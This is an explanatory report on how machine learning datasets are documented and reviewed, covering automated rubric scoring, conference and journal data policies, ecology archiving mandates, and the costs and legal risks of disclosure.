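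The assessment does not cover whether a benchmark measures what it should, which Reuel and colleagues thought would require experts in each field. Their scores mainly reflect what developers supply and explain, so correcting wrong answers in a benchmark would probably barely change its score. This matters for MMLU, in which about 6.5% of questions contain errors, according to an estimate cited in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model.

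### Measuring a claim such as "diverse"

Reviewers could hold authors to their own claims instead of applying the same criteria to every dataset. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, examined 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. The creators used "diverse" to describe anything from weather and clothing to verbs and annotators' personalities. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data, and 56.3% came with details of quality control.

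Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or prejudice. Zhao and colleagues borrow their method, which is to define a concept, choose something observable to stand for it, and then test whether the measurement is consistent (reliability) and whether it captures the concept (validity). The Swahili team might support a claim of "diverse Swahili speech" like this:

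| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Define | State that "diverse" means speech from people who grew up in Nairobi and people who grew up in Mombasa |
| Choose an indicator | Ask speakers where they grew up, because the place of recording would misclassify anyone who had moved |
| Test reliability | Have two linguists sort the same 100 recordings by dialect, and report how often they agree |
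| Test validity | Train a speech recogniser on the recordings and try it on another collection of coastal speech. Check that background noise alone does not reveal the city |

The last check could mislead the team. If the Mombasa recordings come from noisy markets, a program may appear to recognise coastal dialect when it has only learned to recognise market noise. Creators of 48.5% of the datasets used model performance as evidence of diversity, but Zhao and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can raise performance.

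Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million photographs that its creators describe as geographically diverse. They praise the creators for defining their measures clearly. But the creators inferred each photograph's country from its caption, so "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state, and they did not publish the instructions that photographers received.

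This approach suits peer review because authors choose the claim and reviewers only have to ask for the evidence. It needs no common scale, but it takes more work than a label, and two teams can define "diverse" so differently that nobody can compare their results. The field still has not settled on a definition, and *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) reports that it is still not always clear which one a paper is using.

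### Reading the paper and reading the data

A model that applies DataRubrics reads the paper but not the dataset, so it could find the team's definition of "diverse" but could not process the recordings themselves.

A paper may not contain everything its authors have disclosed. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) had a language model score the documentation of 26 models that write code, on 20 ethical subjects such as consent and wages. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when the scorer read only each system's main information page, and 2.82 when it also read the documents that page referred to. A scorer that ignored a dataset's datasheet and Croissant file would similarly mark authors down for omitting information they had published. Xu and colleagues present their scores as measures of disclosure, which can be high even if the disclosed practice is bad.

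Some teams now use language models to examine data directly. For *Jais 3*, the developers collected every benchmark question that at least one strong model got wrong, then had several leading models review those questions for faults. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%), with the share ranging from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in a medical one. This comes much closer to judging quality than anything in DataRubrics. The developers point out that the method misses faulty questions on which every model was marked correct.

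*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a well-known collection of scanned documents, describes a related weakness. A common way to find wrong labels is to train a model on the data and flag the labels to which it assigns a low probability. This works when errors are rare and scattered. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, the model learns it and assigns the wrong labels a high probability. A recogniser trained on the Swahili transcripts might therefore miss the coastal errors that a reviewer would most want to find.

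Automatic checks also produce false alarms. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker, a tool that looks for badly written exam questions. Its results are given as F1 scores, where 1 means that a tool found every flaw without false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66 on questions from language-model benchmarks and 0.39 on questions from education. Newer models may well do better, but a tool that works on one kind of data can do much worse on another.

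Quality checks take far less effort while a team is building a dataset than after publication, and outsiders will generally not do them later, according to the RVL-CDIP audit. *SALUS* (2026) reports that BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, got a corrected development set in November 2025 after a year of user feedback and a review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers. The paper proposes an automated audit that a benchmark's maintainers could repeat after every update.

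### Writing for the scorer

If a model's score affected acceptance, authors would write to raise that score. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how easy this is on 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. They gave a language model each paper and an AI-written review of it, asked it to rewrite the paper, and had AI reviewers score the new version. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the science had not changed. The AI reviewers' scores also correlated only weakly with those of human reviewers (0.15), and more strongly with each other (0.49).

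Clear criteria may reduce the second problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) reports that models' scores came closer to human scores when the models received review guidelines. Writing style also has less influence on a label, such as whether a dataset has a licence, than on an overall score.

One false sentence, such as "Two experts checked every transcript", is enough to change a label. In the 2024 NeurIPS checklist trial, a model accepted details that another model had invented. DataRubrics rightly publishes its criteria and code, but this lets anyone run the scorer on a draft and keep editing until the labels look right. The scorer cannot distinguish honest edits, such as describing guidelines that the team really used, from invented ones. The requirement to cite a section only proves that the sentence is in the paper.

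A conference could limit the damage by using a model to flag possible gaps for reviewers instead of assigning grades. The model might flag that the paper on the Swahili recordings doesn't say who checked the Mombasa transcripts, and the reviewer could then ask. A false alarm would take a minute or two to resolve. Spot checks would deter made-up claims, as they would with checklists, and the organisers could ask to see the guidelines themselves or the log of corrections.

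### Whether venues allow it

Venues have different rules on using language models in peer review. Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that let reviewers use models for writing reviews, while AAAI 2026 supplied its own AI reviews alongside human ones. The NeurIPS dataset track, where DataRubrics would be most useful, forbids reviewers to use models at all.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment, run with the ICML 2026 organisers, that compared two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The stricter policy banned them. The other let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and scores were practically identical. This is reassuring about limited help with reading, but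 the experiment did not test the use of models to grade data.

ICML distinguished between using a model to help understand a paper and using it to criticise one, and DataRubrics would do both. Finding the passage about annotators helps a reviewer understand the paper, while deciding that the quality assurance was inadequate is a criticism. Many reviewers already break such rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict policy admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. Some reviewers will presumably ask a model about a dataset whatever the rules are, each with a different prompt. An official scorer run by the organisers would at least assess every paper in the same way, and authors could see and contest its output during the rebuttal.

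Authors can already use DataRubrics, because the NeurIPS ban covers only reviewers. The Swahili team could run it on an early draft, notice that the quality assurance entry was empty, and have someone from Mombasa check the coastal transcripts before submitting the paper.

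## Data requirements at other conferences, journals and in other sciences

Other leading machine learning conferences generally ask authors for less information about their data than NeurIPS does. ICML, ICLR and CVPR require neither a datasheet nor a metadata file. ECCV's *Guidance to Authors on Contribution Types* also has little on documentation, but the conference threatens to remove a paper if its authors never release the dataset they promised. Journals in ecology and evolution have had data-archiving requirements for longer, and researchers have studied how well those requirements work.

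### Conference rules in 2026

ICML and ICLR cover all of machine learning, while CVPR and ECCV specialise in computer vision. The ICLR rules in the table are for the 2027 conference, whose papers were due in September 2026.

| Venue | What authors should provide | Who checks | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | A statement on the work's impact; data is optional | Reviewers, who can refer a paper for ethics review | No penalty specific to data, but the chairs can reject a paper in extreme ethical cases |
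| ICLR 2027 | Statements on ethics and reproducibility, both only recommended | Reviewers, and anyone who joins the public discussion | No stated penalty |
| CVPR 2026 | Any dataset claimed as a contribution, by the camera-ready deadline; for data about people, ethics approval or an explanation | Reviewers, and an ethics committee for flagged papers | No stated penalty for late data, but the chairs can reject a paper with grave ethical problems |
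| ECCV 2026 | For dataset papers, public data at a stable web address by the camera-ready deadline | Reviewers, then the programme committee | Removal from the proceedings |

ICML requires an impact statement, but authors whose work raises no unusual concerns may copy a standard two-sentence one from the call for papers. ICML's *Research Ethics* adds that authors who use copyrighted datasets should address this in the statement. The careless Swahili team made its own recordings, so it could probably use the standard statement.

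An ICML reviewer could still flag the team's paper, because poor documentation and lack of consent are among the grounds for ethics review. But the ICML review form has no question about dataset documentation, so the reviewer would have to think of it unprompted. Authors may submit data as supplementary material, which reviewers are free to ignore. ICML also tells authors to remove licences from any code they submit, to anonymise it, so reviewers cannot check those licences.

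ICLR lets authors describe their data processing in full in the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read either. However, its review process is unusually open. For two weeks after the reviews appear, anyone with an account can comment publicly under their own name, and authors can revise the paper. A linguist from Mombasa could point out errors in the Swahili transcripts, and the team could correct its claims before the decision. This would take some luck, since the linguist would have to come across the paper and have access to the recordings, which the team doesn't have to release.

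CVPR reviewers check whether a paper properly cites the datasets it uses, and the review form has a field for this. If a paper uses data about people and does not explain how its authors followed ethical principles, reviewers report it to the chairs. CVPR encourages authors who reuse a published dataset to find out whether the people in it consented, but reviewers should not penalise them for leaving this out.

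But CVPR reviewers may find it hard to inspect a new dataset. CVPR bans links that add content to a submission, to protect anonymity and enforce length limits. It allows links to public datasets only if the paper does not claim them as a contribution. A reviewer would therefore see only as much of the Swahili data as fitted in the supplementary files, whereas NeurIPS reviewers must have access to the dataset itself.

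CVPR also has a rule on withdrawn datasets. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan documented in 2021 that researchers kept using such datasets. Under the rule, authors should generally avoid datasets such as MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC-ReID, and if they use one, they must explain in detail why they need it. Reviewers are not allowed to demand a comparison on a withdrawn dataset. This is sensible, because authors might otherwise keep using withdrawn data to satisfy reviewers.

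### ECCV's release rule

ECCV asks authors to choose one of five types for their paper, including "Datasets / Benchmarks". Authors who choose this type must release the data by the camera-ready deadline and include a link to it in the paper. They may require users to fill in a request form for access, as long as they do not refuse it outright. They must declare in the submission which parts of the data they will keep private. Reviewers ignore those parts when judging the contribution, and the programme committee can compare the released files with what the authors promised.

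A team that cannot release its data at all, for legal or ethical reasons, may not claim the data as a contribution. The paper needs another contribution, such as a new method. If the Swahili recordings came from a clinic that refused to share them, the team could still publish an analysis of how speech recognisers fail on coastal speech, but would get no credit for the months it spent recording. This rule protects readers from papers whose main product they can never use, but it also gives researchers less reason to collect sensitive data, even carefully.

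If authors call their paper a methods paper to avoid the release rule, ECCV's programme committee can reclassify it and apply the rule anyway. The penalty is slightly uncertain, because the policy states that a missing dataset "will result" in removal, while the accompanying FAQ states that it "can result" in removal.

The rule sets no conditions on licensing, consent or label quality. The careless Swahili team could comply by posting its files at an address that worked on deadline day. ECCV asks for a stable address but does not require a repository, and a student's web page might look stable enough at the time.

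Smaller tracks that specialise in datasets tend to ask for more. *Resource Papers*, a call from the information and knowledge management conference CIKM, requires authors to discuss ethics and to put data and metadata on a service that issues a DOI. ACM Multimedia's *Call for Dataset Papers* requires authors to describe the data, its licence, how to get access and any ethical issues, and a separate committee reviews the papers. The *Research Track* call from KDD, a data mining conference, announced a Datasets and Benchmarks track for the second of its two submission rounds in 2026. A specialised track can set rules that would make little sense for a theory paper, but authors who find the rules too demanding can often submit to a general track.

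### How data journals review datasets

The data journal *Scientific Data* publishes "Data Descriptors", which explain how researchers collected and formatted a dataset. As at other journals, editors first check that an article is suitable, then send it to outside experts, who have more to examine than they would with an ordinary article. For a dataset of Swahili recordings, the experts might consider the microphones, how the researchers cleaned the audio, and the software they used. If the researchers added 1,000 recordings a year later, the journal would have to decide whether the new version needed another review.

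In *What Constitutes Peer Review of Data*, Todd Carpenter (2017), who heads the National Information Standards Organization in the United States, compared what journals ask these reviewers to look for. He used the published review policies of 39 journals, most of which publish data papers. The table shows some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Policies that included it (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Initial check by an editor | 36 |
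| Quality of the metadata | 33 |
| Public access or an open licence | 32 |
| Ethics | 28 |
| Suitable methods | 25 |
| Clear account of how researchers collected the data | 23 |
| Units of measurement | 22 |
| Errors of technique, fact or calculation | 18 |
| A DOI for the dataset | 10 |
| Anonymisation | 5 |
| Plausibility of the data | 1 |
| Provenance | 0 |

No criterion appeared in all 39 policies. Carpenter also compared the policies with 23 criteria that Lawrence and colleagues had proposed in 2011. Eight of those criteria each appeared in fewer than a third of the policies. Several of the eight were about the data itself, such as whether its creators had documented anomalies.

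In a 2015 survey that Carpenter cites, 90% of respondents expected reviewers to assess a dataset's methods, and 61% expected them to judge whether the data was plausible. About 64% of the policies covered methods, but only one mentioned plausibility. A reviewer could follow most of these policies exactly and still approve the Swahili dataset without questioning the many odd sentences in the Mombasa transcripts.

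Carpenter suggests that journals tend to include what reviewers can easily assess. That fits the emphasis on metadata, but it does not explain why only ten policies mentioned a DOI, which anyone can check for, while 25 asked for an assessment of whether the methods are suitable, which takes expertise. Journals may have adapted their existing criteria for articles, which have methods sections but seldom have checksums.

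Some disagreement between journals is reasonable. Units matter a great deal for soil measurements but hardly at all for transcripts, and a journal that never publishes data about people doesn't need a rule on anonymisation. The survey covers only the journals' published policies. Under one policy, reviewers would examine "all aspects" of the paper and dataset, which could mean a very thorough review or a superficial one. Reviewers may well learn about provenance from researchers' account of how they collected the data, even though the word appeared in none of the policies. The policies are now about nine years old, and some journals have probably revised theirs.

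The survey still shows that machine learning conferences cannot adopt an established standard from data journals, because there was none in 2017. Data papers also don't necessarily contain more of what machine learning researchers need, since far fewer data papers than NeurIPS dataset track papers discuss how well their data generalises.

Reuse is good evidence that people can download and open a dataset, but weaker evidence that the dataset is accurate, because few users check it against the original source. Some researchers argue that reuse is a form of review, since people will not keep using and citing a dataset they distrust, but people used the German bank records for decades with wrong descriptions.

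Carpenter also describes a distinction by Sarah Callaghan and colleagues that helps in deciding who should check what. A dataset has technical quality if it is complete, has good metadata and uses suitable file formats. Its scientific quality depends on whether its creators collected it properly and whether the contents are believable. Repository staff or software can check that all 5,000 Swahili recordings open and have a transcript, but only someone who understands coastal Swahili can tell whether the transcripts are right. A few repositories, including Dryad and the Qualitative Data Repository, review data when researchers deposit it.

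### What archiving mandates have achieved

Ordinary journals publish far more papers than data journals, and many now have rules about the data behind those papers. The weakest common rule requires authors to supply data "upon request". Stricter journals require a data availability statement, a short passage telling readers where the data is, and the strictest also require authors to deposit the data in a public archive.

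Journals in ecology and evolution came to require data archiving fairly quickly. Dryad, a repository for data behind published papers, launched in 2008 and gave journals a place to direct authors. A group of journals then adopted a shared policy that made archiving a condition of publication. Authors could delay release for up to a year, and editors could grant exceptions for sensitive information, such as the location of an endangered species. Supporters of the policy often pointed to GenBank, the public archive of genetic sequences, which became nearly complete after journals began to require deposits.

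Researchers who promise to share data on request often don't. *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing* (Sholler, Ram and colleagues, 2018) describes a test by Victoria Stodden and colleagues, who chose 204 papers at random from the journal *Science* and asked the authors for their data and code. They received something for 44% of the papers (about 90) and had enough to reproduce the findings for 26% (about 53). Stodden and colleagues considered this "an improvement over no policy". If the Swahili team's paper had been typical of that sample, a reader who asked for the recordings would probably have received nothing.

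These requests covered code as well as data, so the figures would differ for data alone, but they show how much less effective a policy is when compliance depends on an author answering an email, possibly years later. Deposits were even rarer when journals left them to authors. Carpenter cites a study of 500 papers from 50 leading journals in 2009, of which only 47 (9%) had their full raw data online. The 9% is not directly comparable with the 44%, because some authors who had not posted their full data might have sent it on request.

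In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (2013), Timothy Vines and colleagues compared journal policies by looking for the data behind published papers. They chose papers that all used the same kind of genetic analysis, so that differences between types of data would not distort the results. Journals that only recommended archiving did little better than those with no policy. The data were far more likely to be online if the journal required authors both to archive them and to state in the paper where they were.

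Vines and colleagues could not assign policies to journals at random, so a journal with a strict policy may attract authors who would have shared their data anyway. But a gap that large is hard to explain by this alone. The gap also matches how NeurIPS authors treated the compulsory and optional Croissant fields in 2025.

Getting authors to deposit files does not guarantee that anyone can use them. Sholler and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dominique Roche and colleagues, which examined the data behind papers in leading ecology journals and found that 56% of the datasets were incomplete and that researchers had archived 64% in a way that partly or entirely prevented reuse. A deposit of the Swahili audio without the transcripts would be incomplete. A deposit with both would be complete but almost useless if the file names did not show which transcript belonged to which recording.

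### Why archived data was often poor

Sholler and colleagues wanted to know why journals with compulsory policies ended up with such data. They interviewed 20 people connected with ten ecology and evolution journals that had introduced formal data policies between 2013 and 2015. Eight of the interviewees were editors or editors-in-chief, six were associate or assistant editors, and six worked for repositories or publishers.

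None of the ten journals asked anyone to examine datasets systematically. Some told reviewers to check that the paper contained a link, and others encouraged them to click on it. Editors chose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject and "hoped" they would look at the data as well. One associate editor estimated that perhaps one review in ten raised a problem with the dataset. Editors held authors mainly responsible for quality and generally trusted them. One editor-in-chief described accepting files in formats that the staff could not open.

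Every editor said the penalty for breaking the policy was refusal to publish. They rarely if ever used it, and none could recall a rejected paper when the interviewers asked for examples. Three associate editors remembered delaying a paper. In two cases the authors had not supplied a link, and in the third the editor negotiated a partial release to protect an endangered species.

The penalty may have worked even though no papers were rejected, because authors may have deposited their data expecting the journal to insist. Sholler and colleagues are more concerned that journals generally enforced the policy after reviewers had accepted the paper. At that point, authors had good reason to upload something quickly but little reason to make it good, and nobody with the relevant expertise would look at the data afterwards.

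Authors objected less than expected. At one journal, only one author in two years had refused outright, writing, "My career depends on my exclusive access to these data." At another, authors protested at first because they thought they had to submit all the raw data from a project, but stopped once the journal explained that it wanted only the data behind the figures. Editors attributed the general acceptance to ecology's long history of shared projects, to younger researchers who had grown up with open data, and to the low commercial value of most ecological data.

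Agreeing on what a good deposit contains was much harder. One associate editor described long discussions about how detailed and well annotated the data should be, and concluded that with volunteers "it just blows up in your face". Journals therefore handled problems case by case.

These are editors' accounts of their own journals, and the researchers did not inspect the datasets. But the editors had little incentive to understate how carefully they checked data, so the finding that nobody checked it systematically is fairly credible. The lack of systematic checking could plausibly explain the poor archives that Roche and colleagues found, though this does not prove that better checking would have prevented them.

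### What carries over to machine learning

The case for making deposits compulsory carries over well to machine learning. Recommending deposits achieved little in either field, but authors mostly complied when a venue required something specific. There is less evidence on whether someone has to check the data. Staff at some of the ecology journals confirmed that data was present before publishing a paper, which helps ensure that a link exists. None of these studies compared journals that examined the contents of datasets with journals that did not, so it is only a reasonable guess that examining the contents helps.

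ECCV and CVPR may repeat the ecology journals' experience, because their release rules also take effect after acceptance. Both conferences will probably get links, but they have given authors no new reason to improve the linked data. NeurIPS requires the data at submission, so reviewers can examine it while it can still affect the decision.

Conferences also cannot enforce their rules the way journals do. An associate editor who finds a link missing can hold the paper for a month, which only moves it to a later issue. A conference has a fixed date, so its organisers must either publish the paper with the others or drop it. Dropping an accepted paper because a repository was down for a weekend would seem harsh, and organisers may be reluctant to do it. A milder penalty could be to print a notice on the paper until the data appears, or to let the authors present the paper but leave it out of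 the published proceedings until they comply.

The datasets also differ in size. The ecology policies often cover only the data behind a paper's figures and tables, which may fit in a spreadsheet that a reviewer can open in a minute. In machine learning, the data behind a single row of results may be the entire training set. According to NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*, the 2025 dataset track expected authors to make even datasets larger than a terabyte available in full by the paper deadline. Downloading one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. A mandate can still require authors to deposit such a dataset, but reviewers will have to rely on samples and software to check it.

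Ecologists usually measure their own data, so they can decide to publish it. Someone who has scraped a million web pages does not own the text or photographs on them, and the law on redistributing them is unsettled in many countries. Requiring public release could push authors into publishing other people's work without permission. They could instead release a list of web addresses, but the pages will gradually disappear, as tweets did for researchers who could share only ID numbers. ICML asks authors to acknowledge and address copyrighted material, which at least allows for the legal uncertainty. ECCV is stricter and gives authors no credit for data they cannot legally release.

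GenBank could use one format for nearly all its data because genetic sequences from different laboratories look much alike. Few other archives share this advantage. Machine learning data is as varied as ecological data, but parts of it are fairly uniform. For example, most speech datasets consist of recordings, transcripts and some information about the speakers. One editor in the ecology study wanted to work out expectations for each subfield and type of data with the people who use it. Speech researchers could do the same, perhaps starting from the extra datasheet questions that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues wrote for them.

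Journals can also bring in outside reviewers. *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* partners with rOpenSci, a group that reviews scientific software. Authors can send their software to rOpenSci for a detailed check, and in return they get publicity and help maintaining it. A speech conference could make a similar arrangement with a language archive. The archive would check and keep the Swahili team's files, and the reviewers could concentrate on whether the recordings support the paper's claims.

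## The costs of requirements and the objections to them

One objection to data requirements is that they can become box-ticking. They also take reviewers' time, may burden small teams most, and can give lawyers evidence against authors who are candid about their data. One form may not suit every kind of data, and conference rules do not bind companies that publish little about their data. Some researchers would rather correct errors after publication, reward good curation, or pay professionals to curate data.

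### Too few reviewers

The number of papers is growing much faster than the number of people who can review them. ACL Rolling Review received 17,087 submissions in May 2026, 62% more than in January, according to its *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). Its pool of reviewers grew by only 23%, to 10,636, and the number of area chairs hardly changed. At three reviews per paper, the average reviewer's load would have risen from 3.7 papers to 4.8. The organisers relaxed the requirements for becoming a reviewer, gave more work to authors with several submissions, and acknowledged that the quality of reviews might suffer.

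ACL Rolling Review has begun to ration reviewing. According to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), about 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and some were spam. Since October, the service has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors must name a qualified person who vouches for the paper and will review or chair. Each person can support two papers, and papers without one enter a lottery for any spare places. The organisers decided against a free first submission for newcomers because most people whose papers contributed no reviewing had submitted only one paper, and together they had overloaded everyone else.

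In such a system, reviewers who spend time on data have less time for other work. With three reviewers per paper, an extra 15 minutes each on the data behind every May submission would have taken about 12,800 hours in total, and the specialist reading that the Toronto group proposed takes far longer per paper. Reviewers also have little incentive to do more. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "uncompensated volunteers or conscripts".

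The best reply is that software can do much of the checking before a paper reaches a reviewer. In October 2026, ACL Rolling Review introduced automatic checks for many formatting problems and a checklist form in which one answer can determine which questions come next. The new form could prevent many of the contradictions that Jinnath and Zhao found. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) argue that checklists and manual checks help but take too much effort to work at scale. They propose a machine-readable format for describing evaluations as well as datasets.

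The shortage is therefore a strong argument against asking volunteers to read more, but a weak one against automatic checks. It also limits what a requirement can achieve, because no automatic check now in use at these venues would find the errors in the Mombasa transcripts.

### Small teams and difficult data

Much of the work of documentation is the same for a small dataset as for a large one. Suppose a full account of consent, sources and known errors takes 60 hours. A company can give the job to its data staff, but in a two-person team building a Swahili dataset, one person would have to spend a week and a half on it full-time. Hosting can also be harder for a small team. Uploading a terabyte of video at 10 megabits a second would take about nine days.

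Documentation requirements can also conflict with privacy in small language communities. Details such as a speaker's town, age and dialect help users judge the data, but in a community of a few thousand people they may identify the speaker. The team has to choose how much to disclose, often without a lawyer or an experienced ethics board to advise it.

Most of the published argument about unequal burdens concerns laws rather than conference requirements. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed the delay of a California bill on AI transparency, arguing that the bill threatened small developers. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the bill. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, support better disclosure but warn against policies that overburden small companies without changing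 what large ones do.

*The Common Pile v0.1* gives some idea of the work involved. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models and data, spent two years with about a dozen partners assembling 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text. The team consulted legal experts about which licences were open enough. People had to check sources by hand because software could not identify licences reliably, except for program code. Whether a work is in the public domain also depends on the country.

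Others consider the costs small. *Policy Questions Blog 1*, Hugging Face's remarks for a US government advisory panel, describes documentation and access to data as beneficial and available "at marginal cost". Most authors in the 2025 NeurIPS survey also had no trouble with hosting. But the survey missed anyone who gave up before submitting a paper, and NeurIPS did not report the answers by country or team size. Nobody has measured how many small teams the rules deter.

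Venues could reduce the burden without dropping the rules by asking for less when a dataset is small and low-risk, accepting dialect regions instead of towns, and offering help before the deadline. Requirements can also benefit small teams. A reviewer who can see that the Swahili recordings have consent forms, a licence and measured error rates can judge the dataset on more than its size.

### Candour and lawsuits

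Honest documentation can become evidence in court. In September 2025, the writers Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple, alleging that it had trained its AI on pirated books. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025), their complaint cited Apple's disclosure that it had used the public dataset RedPajama. Until April 2024, RedPajama was described on Hugging Face as containing Books3, a collection of pirated books. 9to5Mac traces the disclosure to Apple's paper on OpenELM, its openly released language model.

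The complaint thus drew on both a research paper and a dataset's documentation, and would have been harder to write if either had been vaguer. A later suit also relied on datasets Apple had acknowledged using, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With AI Copyright Lawsuit Filed by ‘Lady Emily’ Author*.

EleutherAI argues that such lawsuits have sharply reduced what companies disclose without much changing where they get their data. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that lawsuits had stopped them from publishing work on data. EleutherAI's own earlier dataset, the Pile, included Books3 and went offline under pressure from rightsholders, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

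The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also links companies' growing secrecy to legal uncertainty. But Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* mentions competition as well as liability, and the two are hard to separate.

Academic researchers face some of the same risks. Under European law, people who share a dataset containing copyrighted material may be liable for distributing it, and a disclaimer in the licence usually won't protect them, according to *PETLP* (2025), a guide to using social media data in AI research. A rule that requires public hosting can therefore create a risk that a team would have avoided by keeping its data private. A rule that asks for detailed sources but accepts a description as vague as "publicly available web text" favours teams that give less detail.

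One reply is that using the books creates the legal problem, and secrecy only makes it harder for their authors to find out. Another is that researchers can choose safer data. EleutherAI trained two models on its openly licensed text, and they performed about as well as leading models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed data. In smaller tests, however, its dataset did worse than FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages drawn from a much larger pool.

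Documentation also helps the team that writes it. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), which looks at music research, points out that good records help researchers find duplicates and overlaps between datasets, which can put test examples in the training data and inflate a model's score.

None of this protects an author who has already used doubtful data, and a conference cannot offer legal immunity. Gebru and colleagues replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, but the Apple complaint shows that facts can be just as useful to an opponent. Requirements work better for a team that knows about them in advance. If the Swahili team discovers during recording that 200 consent forms are missing, it can ask the speakers to sign or leave those recordings out, whereas discovering this the night before the deadline gives it a reason to answer vaguely.

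### One form for different kinds of data

A general form can cover the licence and known biases of any dataset, but it may omit the questions that matter most in a particular field. The table gives some examples.

| Kind of data | What a specialist might also ask |
|---|---|
| Medical images | Which scanners did the hospitals use? How did doctors confirm each diagnosis? Are images of one patient in both the training and the test data? |
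| A simulator that generates driving scenes | Which settings and random seeds reproduce the published results? Do simulated cars brake like real ones? |
| Text written by a language model | Which model and prompts did the team use? How did it remove bad output? |

Some data is not a fixed set of files. AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, depends on YouTube videos, which their owners can delete. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* notes that someone who downloaded it again in 2023 could get only about 84% of the original balanced training set. A checksum for the list of links would still match despite the missing sounds. Shen and colleagues describe a newer difficulty with models that generate many candidate answers to a question and use a checker to help choose between them. The performance of these models depends partly on data that did not exist before the test.

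Specialised datasets also need reviewers who know the subject. After the 2025 round, NeurIPS reported that each paper needed experts in both data and its subject, and that its reviewer pool covered too few fields. It also called for shared ways to judge whether a dataset is representative, and suggested that papers might include a section on demonstrated impact.

The usual answer is a short common core with extra questions for each field, such as those Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues wrote for speech. A licence, a version number and a working link are useful for nearly any dataset. This largely meets the objection for established fields, if someone writes and updates the extra questions. It helps less with new kinds of data, where nobody yet knows what to ask and an open question about limitations may be more useful than a detailed form designed for something else.

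### Companies that publish little

Conference rules apply only to people who submit papers. OpenAI published the composition of the training data for GPT-3 but released no such information for GPT-4, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*. No conference could have required OpenAI to release it. A strict conference may therefore place heavy demands on a Swahili dataset with 5,000 recordings while the most widely used models escape scrutiny.

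Lawmakers have tried to regulate the companies directly. The table compares the NeurIPS rules with two laws, drawing on Shen and colleagues and on a newsletter article, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

| | NeurIPS dataset track | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Authors who submit a new dataset | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, whatever their size | Developers of general-purpose AI models |
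| What they disclose | The data, core metadata and eight RAI fields | A "high-level summary" on 12 topics, such as sources, copyright and personal information | A summary of the training data, on an official template |
| Who enforces it | Organisers and reviewers | No designated agency, but probably the state's Attorney General | The European Commission |
| Main penalty | Desk rejection | Up to $2,500 per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

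California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first disclosures gave little detail. Shen and colleagues compared those of three companies. OpenAI posted a short document that listed broad categories such as public data, partners' data and synthetic data. Google also posted a brief statement, but acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquired and processed data. None of the disclosures was specific enough for people to find out whether a company had used their work, which would require some way to search the training data.

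The law itself is part of the reason, because legislators weakened it before it passed. They replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of exact counts. Developers also have weak incentives to disclose. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for non-disclosure to a copyright suit. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, for example, cost $1.5 billion.

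Even this modest law may not survive a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company. An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

The requirements would also be hard to enforce. Shen and colleagues point to food labels, which inspired several templates for documenting data. In 1994, the US food regulator found that 48% of products in a random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later gave up random checks. Consent would be harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because nobody can tell from a finished model whether the people in its training data consented.

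Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even detailed lists of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because nobody can challenge the decisions behind a dataset without knowing the reasons for them. Large AI companies, for example, collect web pages with their own programs, and outsiders do not know how these programs select pages. The selection can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Orr also objects that documentation written afterwards makes a messy process look tidy and conceals the alternatives.

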